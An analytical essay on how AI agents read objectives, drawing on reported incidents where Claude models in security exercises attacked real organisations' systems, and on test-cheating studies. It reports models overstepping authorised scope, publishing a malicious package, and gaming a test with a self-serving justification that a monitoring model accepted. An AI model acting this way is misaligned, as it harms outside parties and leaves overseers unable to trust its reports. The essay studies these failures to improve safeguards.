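In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise that involved attacking a fictional company's machine to find a hidden piece of information. The evaluators told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. They did not tell it which systems the exercise covered.

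The absence of an internet connection was what Zave and Jackson would call a domain assumption, though Anthropic doesn't use the term. The open-ended instruction to find the information seemed not to need limits while this assumption held, because following it could harm nobody outside the exercise. The lack of limits mattered a great deal once the assumption failed and outsiders could be harmed.

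Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the incident, the model described its surroundings in its reasoning as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each output it had received, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so for only 1% during the incident.

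In such a situation, an agent that treats its instructions as fallible evidence should eventually stop believing them. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that it has no internet access, then sees ten independent signs to the contrary, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should then be about 91% sure that the instructions are wrong. In practice the signs would not be independent, because a good simulation would imitate many of them at once. That is a reason to run a test that could distinguish the real internet from a simulation, which Mythos 5 never did systematically.

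Recognizing that its target might be real did not keep the model in its sandbox, either. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to uploading the package and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it acted outside its sandbox about as often as before. It abandoned the planned upload only when a message told it outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

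Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had found a real company, but the company's name was nearly identical to the fictional target's, and Opus assumed the exercise included it. In effect, it took the task to permit more than anyone had authorised. Anthropic replayed this incident too, with different additions.

| Addition to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still engaged with the company's system |
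| --- | --- |
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because Opus had already accepted that. It had failed to question its own authority. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised, but always acknowledged that it had no such permission when asked who exactly had authorised it and whether this covered a real company's system.

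In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but the command for giving up failed because of a second misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session, and in the meantime broke into an outside organisation's system. ImpossibleBench suggests that giving models a way to give up can prevent a lot of bad behaviour, but that option has to work.

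A model's account of how it read an objective is also weak evidence of what it understood. Anthropic found three of the incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs and published a first report in July 2026. The report attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' stated beliefs had not justified such strong claims about what they actually believed.

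Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true. The lower rate is encouraging, but this test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

### The letter and the purpose

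Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish long prose documents about how their models should behave. Because the models can follow an argument, these requirements documents can give reasons as well as rules.

A stated reason can partly replace a written domain assumption. If the evaluators in the security exercises had written "you may attack anything you can reach, because nothing here is real", a reader could have seen that the permission depended on the environment being simulated. The permission alone would not have shown when it stopped applying. None of the experiments described here tests whether models make good use of such reasons, and Mythos 5 might well have explained away the evidence even if it had been given one.

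The main argument for literal compliance is that people can predict and check it. Zhong and colleagues can count cheats without guessing anyone's motives, because the task description defines which answers are right. Explicit wording also had some of the largest effects in these experiments. An instruction to stop if the tests were flawed nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the programming problems, and an operator's note kept Opus 4.7 away from the real company altogether.

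A written instruction's influence can fade quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if it was three turns old.

An agent that interprets an objective by its purpose can also invent a convenient purpose. In one of the impossible tasks, the agent had to make a database tool use new names for two settings instead of the outdated ones, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility, which programmers often want. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Another model, which was checking the work for cheating, accepted the explanation.

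Literal compliance can fail when the text is contradictory or incomplete. When a description and its tests conflict, no program can satisfy both, so the agent needs some other basis for choosing. In the security exercises, the instructions didn't forbid attacks on outsiders, so a literal agent would have had no reason to spare a real company even if it had recognized that the company was real.

The two kinds of reading conflict less if an agent uses them for different decisions. It could use the apparent purpose to notice that a text is defective and hold back, but require explicit permission before doing more than the text allows. A coding agent would then report a flawed test instead of writing a special case for it, and Opus 4.7 would have asked about the real company before interacting with it. This extends the earlier suggestion that a robot should follow inferred prohibitions but ask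 before relying on inferred permissions. The agent's questions and reports would also leave a record that people could check.

The approach would slow agents down when the missing permission is obvious to everyone, and it can't help when the agent doesn't notice a gap. No model resolved more than 36% of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' software tasks.
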